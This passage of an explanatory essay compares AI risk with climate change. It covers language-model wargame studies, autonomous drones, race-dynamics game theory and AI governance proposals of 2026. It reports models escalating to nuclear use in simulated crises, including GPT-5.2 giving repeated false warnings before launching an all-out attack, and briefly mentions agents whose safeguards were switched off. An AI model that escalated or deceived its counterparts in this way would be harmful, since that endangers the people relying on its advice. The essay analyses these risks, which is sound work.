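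Opposing machines can also react to each other in ways that neither side tested. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9%, and most of the loss disappeared within half an hour. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped to stop the fall, but two hostile armies have no shared authority that could pause both sides' systems.

Some leaders may even want to give up control, because automatic retaliation makes a nuclear threat more believable when carrying it out would be suicidal. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that found this effect. Automatic retaliation would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

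### Language models at war

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of how language models behave in international crises. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Games began in peacetime or after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to make it helpful and safe.

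Those games had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate teams in the same game. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the models agreed with the experts on about half of the actions. Where they differed, the models could be more aggressive.

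The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they took also depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion between the players or simply state what the team would do. The simulated players barely engaged with one another, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A model may therefore match an average team's choices without reproducing the arguments that lead a real team to change its mind.

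Payne tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In nine games the models were told only of a 40-turn maximum, and in the other twelve they faced a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

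On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. Any action at or above the level of nuclear signalling had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps higher, and only the side that took the action knew that the extra escalation was accidental.

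Each model played 14 games. The table gives the share of those games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Tactical use" or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure probably needs correcting, because his "tactical use" category includes every higher step on the scale, and two of those steps are only threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the 95% as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats. Strategic nuclear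 war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident raised it to the maximum.

The models seldom backed down. After an opponent's nuclear-level action, including signalling, they de-escalated 25% of the time. After an action in the "tactical use" category, the rate was 18% in Payne's main text and 14% (4 of 28) in his appendix. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest choice was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

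GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when games had a deadline. It entered the "tactical use" category in every game with a deadline and won 75% of them, whereas without one it lost every game against the other models and entered that category in only 17%. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted that it would only make a threat. GPT-5.2 then launched an all-out attack. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

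### What simulated play can show

The game's rules encouraged escalation. Models lost territory by making concessions and could win by attacking their rival's cities. The game counted an all-out attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn, although a real nuclear power would probably have weapons left to retaliate with. Some scenarios also directed the models toward particular actions. The instructions for the first-strike scenario said that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction, so a model that struck first was partly following instructions.

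The accidents added to the bias. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, points out that they could only escalate an action. There were 46 accidents in 21 games. Both accidents that led to strategic war ended the game, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain that it had not meant to go so far.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation in a game without a fixed list of moves. Models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute set their own goals and avoided war, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they do not claim to know what caused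 the difference.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) look for the cause in the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data.

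Neither explanation accounts for the differences between models in the same scenario. In Payne's test of an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. Some of this difference could be luck, because 21 games are too few to establish a model's habits. Newer models may also behave differently.

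Panda and Reddie object more broadly that these games provide data about language models, not people. Neither these games nor human wargames put a real city at risk, but human players have families and bring fears and professional habits from outside the game. The 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

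Humans would also make the final decision. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. The experiments are therefore most useful as tests of possible advisers. They give good reason to distrust a model that has seemed cautious only in calm conditions, because its advice may change under a deadline or with an added objective. But none of the experiments tested whether a frightened leader would follow that advice.

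### Targeting in Ukraine and Gaza

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it chose its exact target, probably propane tanks, without a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, said this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

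The investigators found Nvidia minicomputers and no antennas in the drones that struck the city. A drone without an antenna could also fly to fixed coordinates, so these parts alone do not establish that a drone chose its own target. The unencrypted software is stronger evidence, because Ukrainian experts said they found in it the kinds of objects the drone could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of two recovered drones showed its product. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and most of the analysis comes from one side in the war.

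The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) opens with this strike, but the strike was probably not the first killing by an autonomous drone. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that about two years earlier it sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also said his country tested fully autonomous systems against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said they killed no civilians, as the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net reported in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*.

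Both armies have strong reasons to continue automating their drones. Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and pilots have become major targets. A drone that needs no link avoids both problems, but without a receiver it cannot get an order to turn back. The main danger in an ongoing war is to civilians, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, a government that launched such drones by mistake might be unable to stop them.

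Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises questions about human oversight of targeting. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham reported that an Israeli system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently.

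If the officers' account is accurate, a rule that a human must approve every strike achieves little when that person has neither the time nor the information to object. But people also set the limits on how many civilians a strike could kill, and those choices did not depend on AI. The wars in Gaza and Ukraine were already under way, so neither is an example of automation starting a war.

### Promises to keep humans in control

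In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The 2024 agreement has no means of verification and covers only that decision, which leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and advice to leaders. A president could therefore make the final decision personally but base it on an AI system's mistake.

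Even this limited promise rules out a dangerous design. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. Its designers kept a few officers in a bunker as a final check.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous conventional weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Negotiators have worked on a draft that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, and would require human judgement and control over the rest. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

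The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee vote, and five, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and negotiators under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have until its review conference in November 2026 to present their work. The talks mostly concern civilians and the laws of war, so a treaty might do little to prevent two weapons systems that comply with those laws from escalating a crisis.

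### When machines calm a crisis

Better information has also prevented overreaction. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the data from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and recognised the error within minutes. Early reconnaissance satellites had a slower but larger effect. In 1961 they showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than American officials had feared. After the 1973 war between Egypt and Israel, American-run sensors in the Sinai desert helped each side confirm that the other was not preparing a surprise attack.

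AI could help leaders in a crisis by finding faults in warning data or comparing many explanations for a rival's troop movements. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation and risk. For example, a model could list a harmless explanation that frightened advisers had dismissed. The surveillance that supplies warning data could also help an attacker find hidden missiles, so its effect depends partly on whether both sides can still protect their nuclear forces.

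Replacing people with machines can also lower the stakes. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people. He said that would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. But a government may also send drones on missions it would consider too risky for a pilot, which creates more incidents.

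No known war has begun because of an automated system's mistake. The near misses support both sides of the argument about automation, since machines produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 and people corrected them, in 1979 with the help of other machines. The record is less reassuring about future systems that would act before anyone had time to check.

### Disasters and armed forces

Climate change has no comparable way of turning a mistake into a war within minutes, but it can weaken armed forces or divert them to other work. In 2018, Hurricane Michael damaged almost every building at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, and repairs were expected to cost about $5 billion. During the 2010 floods, Pakistan assigned some 60,000 troops to relief work while it was fighting an insurgency.

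A storm usually gives days of warning and rarely looks like an enemy attack. In March 2019, floodwater covered about a third of Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where the command responsible for American nuclear weapons has its headquarters. Staff had time to move aircraft and protect equipment, and nobody had to decide within minutes whether a foreign government was responsible. A rival could still take advantage of the disruption, as some armed groups seem to have done within their own countries.

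## Why emitters and AI developers do not stop on their own

Almost every government accepts that burning fossil fuels is dangerous, and the heads of several AI companies say that their own products could be dangerous too. Both groups carry on partly because of a collective action problem, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves all of them worse off when everyone does it. Two small games with invented numbers show how this works and why the problem may be easier to solve for AI than for emissions.

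### Ten countries and two developers

Suppose ten countries can each make one cut in emissions. Each cut costs 6 to the country that makes it and brings a benefit of 1 to all ten countries. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 6, which leaves it 4 better off than if nobody had cut. But a country that cuts alone pays 6 for a benefit of 1. If the other nine are already cutting, the tenth gets 9 by holding back and only 4 by joining them. Whatever the others do, each country is 5 better off holding back, so nobody cuts.

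Countries would keep free riding even if they agreed about the danger. If scientists convinced every country that warming was twice as harmful as it had thought, a cut would bring 2 to each country and still cost 6 to the country that made it. Each of the ten countries would now give up 14 by failing to cooperate, but a country would act alone only if its own benefit from a cut rose above 6.

Now suppose two developers race to build a very powerful AI system, worth 100 to whoever finishes first. Each can be careful or rush. Rushing raises a developer's chance of winning, but it also raises *d*, the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each developer a loss of *L*. A developer can expect a payoff of:

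P(win) × 100 × (1 − *d*) − *d* × *L*

If both are careful, *d* is 0 and each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time and *d* is 0.2. If both rush, each again has an even chance of winning, but *d* is 0.4. The expected payoffs are:

| | *L* = 50 | *L* = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One rushes | 62 for the rusher, −2 for the other | −28 for the rusher, −92 for the other |
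| Both rush | 10 each | −170 each |

At *L* = 50, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and expect 10 each, although they could have had 50 each. The better choice switches from rushing to being careful at *L* = 110. At *L* = 500, each developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so they don't need a treaty.

The rivalry is the same in both columns. Nobody has seen such a disaster, so a developer has to act on its beliefs about the size of the loss, *L*. If one developer believes that *L* is 500 and the other believes it is 50, the first is careful, the second rushes, and both face a 20% chance of disaster. Underestimating the probability of disaster also leads a developer to rush. A developer that accepts *L* = 500 but thinks rushing alone would add only 2 percentage points of risk expects a payoff of about 78 from rushing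 against a careful rival.

The contrast with emissions is less clear in practice, because *L* is only the developer's own loss. If criminals used a company's model to shut down hospitals abroad, the company might lose a lawsuit and some customers, but the harm to patients would be far greater. AI developers are in much the same position as emitters when the harm falls on outsiders, since fear for themselves restrains them only from risking disasters that would also kill or ruin them.

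### Races with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more general race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

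If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all settle on the same safety level, from which none of them would gain by departing alone:

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or full safety if this comes to 1 or more

When μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners on safety) and *e* (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and so run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams run no risk and five run a 60% risk. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because cutting corners then matters less to who wins.

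The game with two developers fits this scheme. A developer loses the prize of 100 if a rival wins, and the prize plus *L* if there is a disaster, so the enmity *e* is 100 / (100 + *L*). Enmity is 0.67 when *L* is 50 and 0.17 when *L* is 500. With two uninformed teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 25% in the first case and zero in the second.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. At *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. Averaged over all possible leads, two such teams with μ = 1 run a 67% risk of disaster, compared with 50% when they know nothing about capabilities. By this reasoning, public rankings of AI models could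 make a close race more dangerous, although secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust one another and reach an agreement.

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. But some precautions also improve the product, such as preventing an AI agent from deleting a business's files. Competition may therefore encourage developers to prevent failures that customers notice, but it gives them much less reason to prevent rare disasters that no customer has experienced.

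### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the emissions game, harm grows steadily with each cut that countries fail to make. Some climate damage may instead come at a tipping point, a threshold past which a change sustains itself and is hard to reverse. A known threshold can help countries cooperate, because a country has a selfish reason to cut emissions if its own cut determines whether the world crosses the threshold.

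Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with 400 students in Magdeburg playing in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05, though each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

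When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who expected the others to buy their shares could avoid losing €15 by doing the same. When the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. On average they proposed a target of 166 and pledged 158, but bought 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to miss the threshold, and the tenth had a 93% chance of missing it.

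The players' choices made sense for each of them individually. Once a group had 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who bought it. With the usual €0.05 return, the chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group, but it cost €1 once the buyer had used up the ten cheap chips. Uncertainty about the threshold had led players to free ride again, as they did in the emissions game.

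In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation break down. Their theory predicted that this would happen when the range of possible thresholds was about 16 chips wide. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would reach it, and the others had at least a 30% chance of doing so. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. Climate scientists are far from being able to locate a tipping point that precisely.

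People may fail to stay on the safe side of even a known threshold if doing so is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a similar game in groups of five. When reaching a known threshold took half of the players' money, all 25 groups reached it, compared with 64% of groups when it took three-quarters. Other groups started with a lower, uncertain threshold and learned halfway through that the real one was close to the higher amount. Only 36% of these groups gave that much, even when the warning was very precise.

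Governments have behaved much like the players who did not know the threshold. Their climate pledges fall short of their common target, and their policies fall short of their pledges. But the players were students with €15 at stake, whereas governments negotiate for years and answer to voters.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before loss of control became likely, or whether a single threshold exists. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, warns AI safety advocates against treating the arrival of human-level AI as a cliff edge. Climate campaigners had encouraged people to think of 1.5 °C of warming that way, and when 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that all was not lost.

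### Montreal and Paris

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have ended almost all production of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the treaty's trade restrictions, under which members stopped trading CFCs, and some products that contained them, with countries that stayed outside.

Suppose that in the emissions game, the countries that cut impose a penalty of this kind, worth 6, on any country that does not. If nine are cutting, the tenth now gets 3 by holding back and 4 by joining, so it joins. If nobody else is cutting, nobody imposes the penalty, and holding back is still best. The penalty works only once enough countries expect the others to take part.

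The ozone problem was also easier to begin with. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was already working on substitutes it could sell. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes an American government analysis that put the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefit at more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly from fewer American deaths from skin cancer. The world's largest economy therefore stood to gain from cutting CFCs alone. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that penalties can bring in reluctant countries once a powerful one has its own reason to lead, but it is weaker evidence about cases where no country has such a reason.

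Some of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, called HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw lessons from older treaties in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* and point out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs for decades. Governments agreed to phase them down only in 2016.

On climate change, governments first tried binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and it set no limits for developing countries. Five months before negotiators adopted it in 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty of that kind.

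Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge and reports its progress, but nobody punishes a country that falls short. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators weakened the agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again. The EU has returned to a method closer to the Montreal Protocol's, and from 2026 it charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions from making them.

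Countries have still cut emissions more than the game predicts, largely because cutting has become cheaper. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. China once refused binding targets and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. It now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. If the cost of a cut in the game fell from 6 to 0.5, every country would cut because its own benefit of 1 would exceed the cost.

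### Where cooperation is easier

The table compares some of the conditions that helped the ozone treaty with those for greenhouse gases and frontier AI.

| | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parties | A few chemical companies | Six emitters, counting the EU as one, produce about 60% | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Verification | Production and trade records | Fuel records and satellites | Chips and data centres are visible, but carelessness is not |
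| Substitutes | Available within years | Cheap for electricity, expensive for steel and aviation | None for a developer that wants to sell the best model |
| Who profits | Producers, who could also sell substitutes | Fuel producers and almost everyone who uses energy | Developers, chip makers and users |
| Who is harmed | Everyone, including people in rich countries | Mostly poor countries and later generations | Outsiders in most cases, but developers too in the worst |

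Small groups usually reach agreement faster. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947, while the 125 parties to the talks that began in 1986 needed 91 months. This favours agreement on AI because, according to Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), five companies control the foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which most AI products depend.

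*Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts this handful of developers with billions of emitters. This exaggerates the difference, because governments negotiate on behalf of those billions, and a deal between six governments would cover most emissions. The number of AI developers may also grow as today's methods become cheaper. The essay cites researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, who expect limits on developers to become less workable as this happens and also want societies to prepare for advanced AI. Cihon and colleagues observe that the few states that lead in AI may be the most averse to international rules.

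Governments struggle to tell how far a rival's AI has progressed. Carelessness is even harder to detect, because a careful developer and a reckless one may use the same chips.

The essay also argues that AI developers are harder to restrain because AI is said to offer benefits, such as curing cancer, that nobody claimed for fossil fuels. Fossil fuels have large benefits too, since they still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. But a developer that gives up the most capable model has nothing equivalent to sell, whereas people who want electricity do not much care how it is generated. Slowing down would only delay AI's benefits, though some people who are ill now would die before receiving them.

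### What expert panels can change

The IPCC has assessed climate research since 1988. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so they cannot easily disown the findings later. In 2021 the IPCC called the human influence on warming unequivocal. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2025. We would expect this from the emissions game, because emitters who agree about the danger still have an incentive to free ride.

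Two newer scientific groups cover AI. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. The other is a separate panel of 40 experts, which the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 despite American opposition. The panel summarises evidence but does not recommend policies.

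In principle, these bodies could change behaviour more than the IPCC has. If they convinced both developers in the game that *L* was 500, neither would rush. But they would have to convince even the most confident developer, because one that still believed *L* was 50 would rush anyway. They also have less evidence to offer than the IPCC, because experts on AI disagree about how likely a disaster is and have nothing comparable to the temperature record. Much of the evidence about the newest models belongs to the companies that built them, and a yearly report may describe models that are already out of date.

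### Do AI companies resemble Exxon?

Companies have sometimes understood the dangers of their products before the public did. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines the projections that the oil company's scientists reported in internal documents and published papers between 1977 and 2003. On average, they projected warming of about 0.2 °C per decade. Most of the projections accurately predicted the warming that followed, and they were at least as good as those of independent researchers. The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age, correctly predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable, and reasonably estimated how much carbon people could emit while keeping warming below 2 °C.

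Exxon stressed doubt in public. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing in 1997 that it would probably make little difference to mid-21st-century temperatures whether governments acted then or 20 years later. In 2000 ExxonMobil published a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Geoffrey Supran accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainties, criticising climate models and pretending not to know whether human-caused warming would ever be measurable.

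Robinson Meyer compared Exxon with the AI company Anthropic in Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026). At both companies, researchers concluded that a very profitable product could be catastrophic. One of Exxon's senior scientists warned that humanity had five to ten years before the need for hard choices about energy might become critical.

John Robson, who rejects the idea of a climate crisis, disputes this history in *Artificial insinuations*. He says that Exxon's supposed disinformation campaign consisted of a few full-page advertisements, most of which only asked for proof, and that nobody could have hidden a danger that politicians and journalists discussed for 30 years. He is right that global warming was no secret, but a company can mislead people about a well-known danger by calling it uncertain when its own scientists do not. Exxon also belonged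 to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol.

It is harder to say how much difference Exxon's dishonesty made. The Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 mainly reflected concern about what other countries would do, and that concern would have remained if Exxon had been honest.

People at AI companies have spoken openly about their fears about AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans, according to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

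These figures are much less reliable than Exxon's projections. Exxon's scientists used a physical model to predict a quantity that anyone could later measure, whereas Amodei's 25% is a personal judgement about an unprecedented event. It is therefore too early to say that AI companies "knew" as Exxon did, though they could still mislead the public about test results that only they have seen.

*Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a common suspicion that executives warn about AI to advertise how powerful their products are or to obtain rules that favour the market leaders. That could explain some of what executives say, but not why Coxon gave up his job or why more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in July for a way to slow development. Public warnings have not put investors off Anthropic, however. They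 valued it at $1.5 trillion after its stock-market listing, according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*.

A company can also believe its own warnings and still race. Suppose a developer accepts that *L* is 500 but is sure that its rival will race. If it stays careful, it expects a payoff of −92. If it races too, but believes its own safety work will hold the chance of disaster to 0.15, it expects −32.5, so it races. Its rival may believe the same about itself. If both are wrong and the chance is really 0.4, each can expect −170. Exxon could not argue that its own product was safer, because a barrel of its oil warmed the planet as much as anyone else's. Believing in its own safety work is convenient for a developer that wants to compete, so outsiders have good reason to test that belief.

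### The pacing proposals of 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, wrote that Amodei was right.

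In the game at *L* = 50, both developers would sign a pact to be careful, since it would raise each one's payoff from 10 to 50. But each could then get 62 by secretly rushing. To deter this, the expected penalty has to be more than 12. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught has to be more than 24. If they catch nine in ten, a little over 13 is enough. Evaluators inside the companies could make a pact much easier to enforce by catching more violations, but they achieve little if the companies they catch aren't penalized. They would also have to keep quiet about how close the rivals are, if Armstrong and colleagues are right about the effect of such information.

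Companies can hardly impose the penalty on one another, and competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law unless a government permits the agreement. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Like the Paris Agreement, it relies on reputation, but it has far fewer members to monitor.

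The US–China channel for AI incidents and a new dialogue on advanced AI could help each government learn what the other fears, but neither limits what a developer may build. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners were wrong to write China off as an obstacle, and that talk of an AI arms race suits American companies that want to avoid rules at home. But China's investment in solar power also served its own industry. China may cooperate on AI where it sees a similar advantage, or where both countries fear the same disaster.

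The essay questions some people's expectation that a serious accident would force governments to act, because neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to changes in proportion to the climate problem. The shock of the break-in at Hugging Face likewise gave way to arguments that the testers had deliberately switched off the agents' safeguards. An accident could still affect AI developers more than a flood affects emitters. A flood leaves each country with the same reason to let others pay for cuts, while an AI accident could convince a developer that its own losses would be too large to risk, provided it believed that the same thing could happen to its own systems.

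## How each danger grows, and whether it can be reversed

Agreements to limit emissions or AI development could take years to negotiate, and the time available depends on how the hazards behave. Warming and AI differ in how fast they grow, how predictable they are, whether people can undo them, and whether they change in response to attempts to control them.

### A nearly fixed amount of warming per tonne

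Carbon dioxide affects the climate for so long that the warming it causes depends on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2021 puts the warming from each 1,000 billion tonnes at about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes in a year, the addition is:

0.45 °C × 40 / 1,000 = 0.018 °C

With the ends of the range, it is 0.011 or 0.025 °C.

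Warming rises almost in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as emissions add up, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each new tonne stays in the air.

From 1850 to 2019, people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which by this rule should have caused 1.08 °C of warming. The IPCC's best estimate of the warming by the 2010s is 1.07 °C. The match is partly luck, because methane and other gases added warming while particles from air pollution, which reflect sunlight, offset about as much. Countries are now cleaning up their air, so the particles offset less. Piers Forster and colleagues, in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (2025), estimated that human activity was warming the planet by 0.27 °C per decade, whereas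 carbon dioxide alone would account for a little under 0.2 °C.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects total carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, including those from deforestation. About 150 billion tonnes more would bring warming to 1.5 °C, which would take three and a half years at the present rate. The fossil fuel portion is expected to fall by 0.4%, partly because the conflict in Iran has reduced oil use. At that pace, fossil fuel emissions would take more than 170 years to halve, and the planet would keep warming throughout, because carbon dioxide stops adding to warming only when net emissions reach zero.

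### Thresholds in the climate system

The straight line breaks down if warming sets off changes that continue by themselves. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed 16 possible tipping points in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). Some of their estimates, with ranges in brackets, were:

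| | Warming at the threshold | Time for the change to unfold |
|---|---|---|
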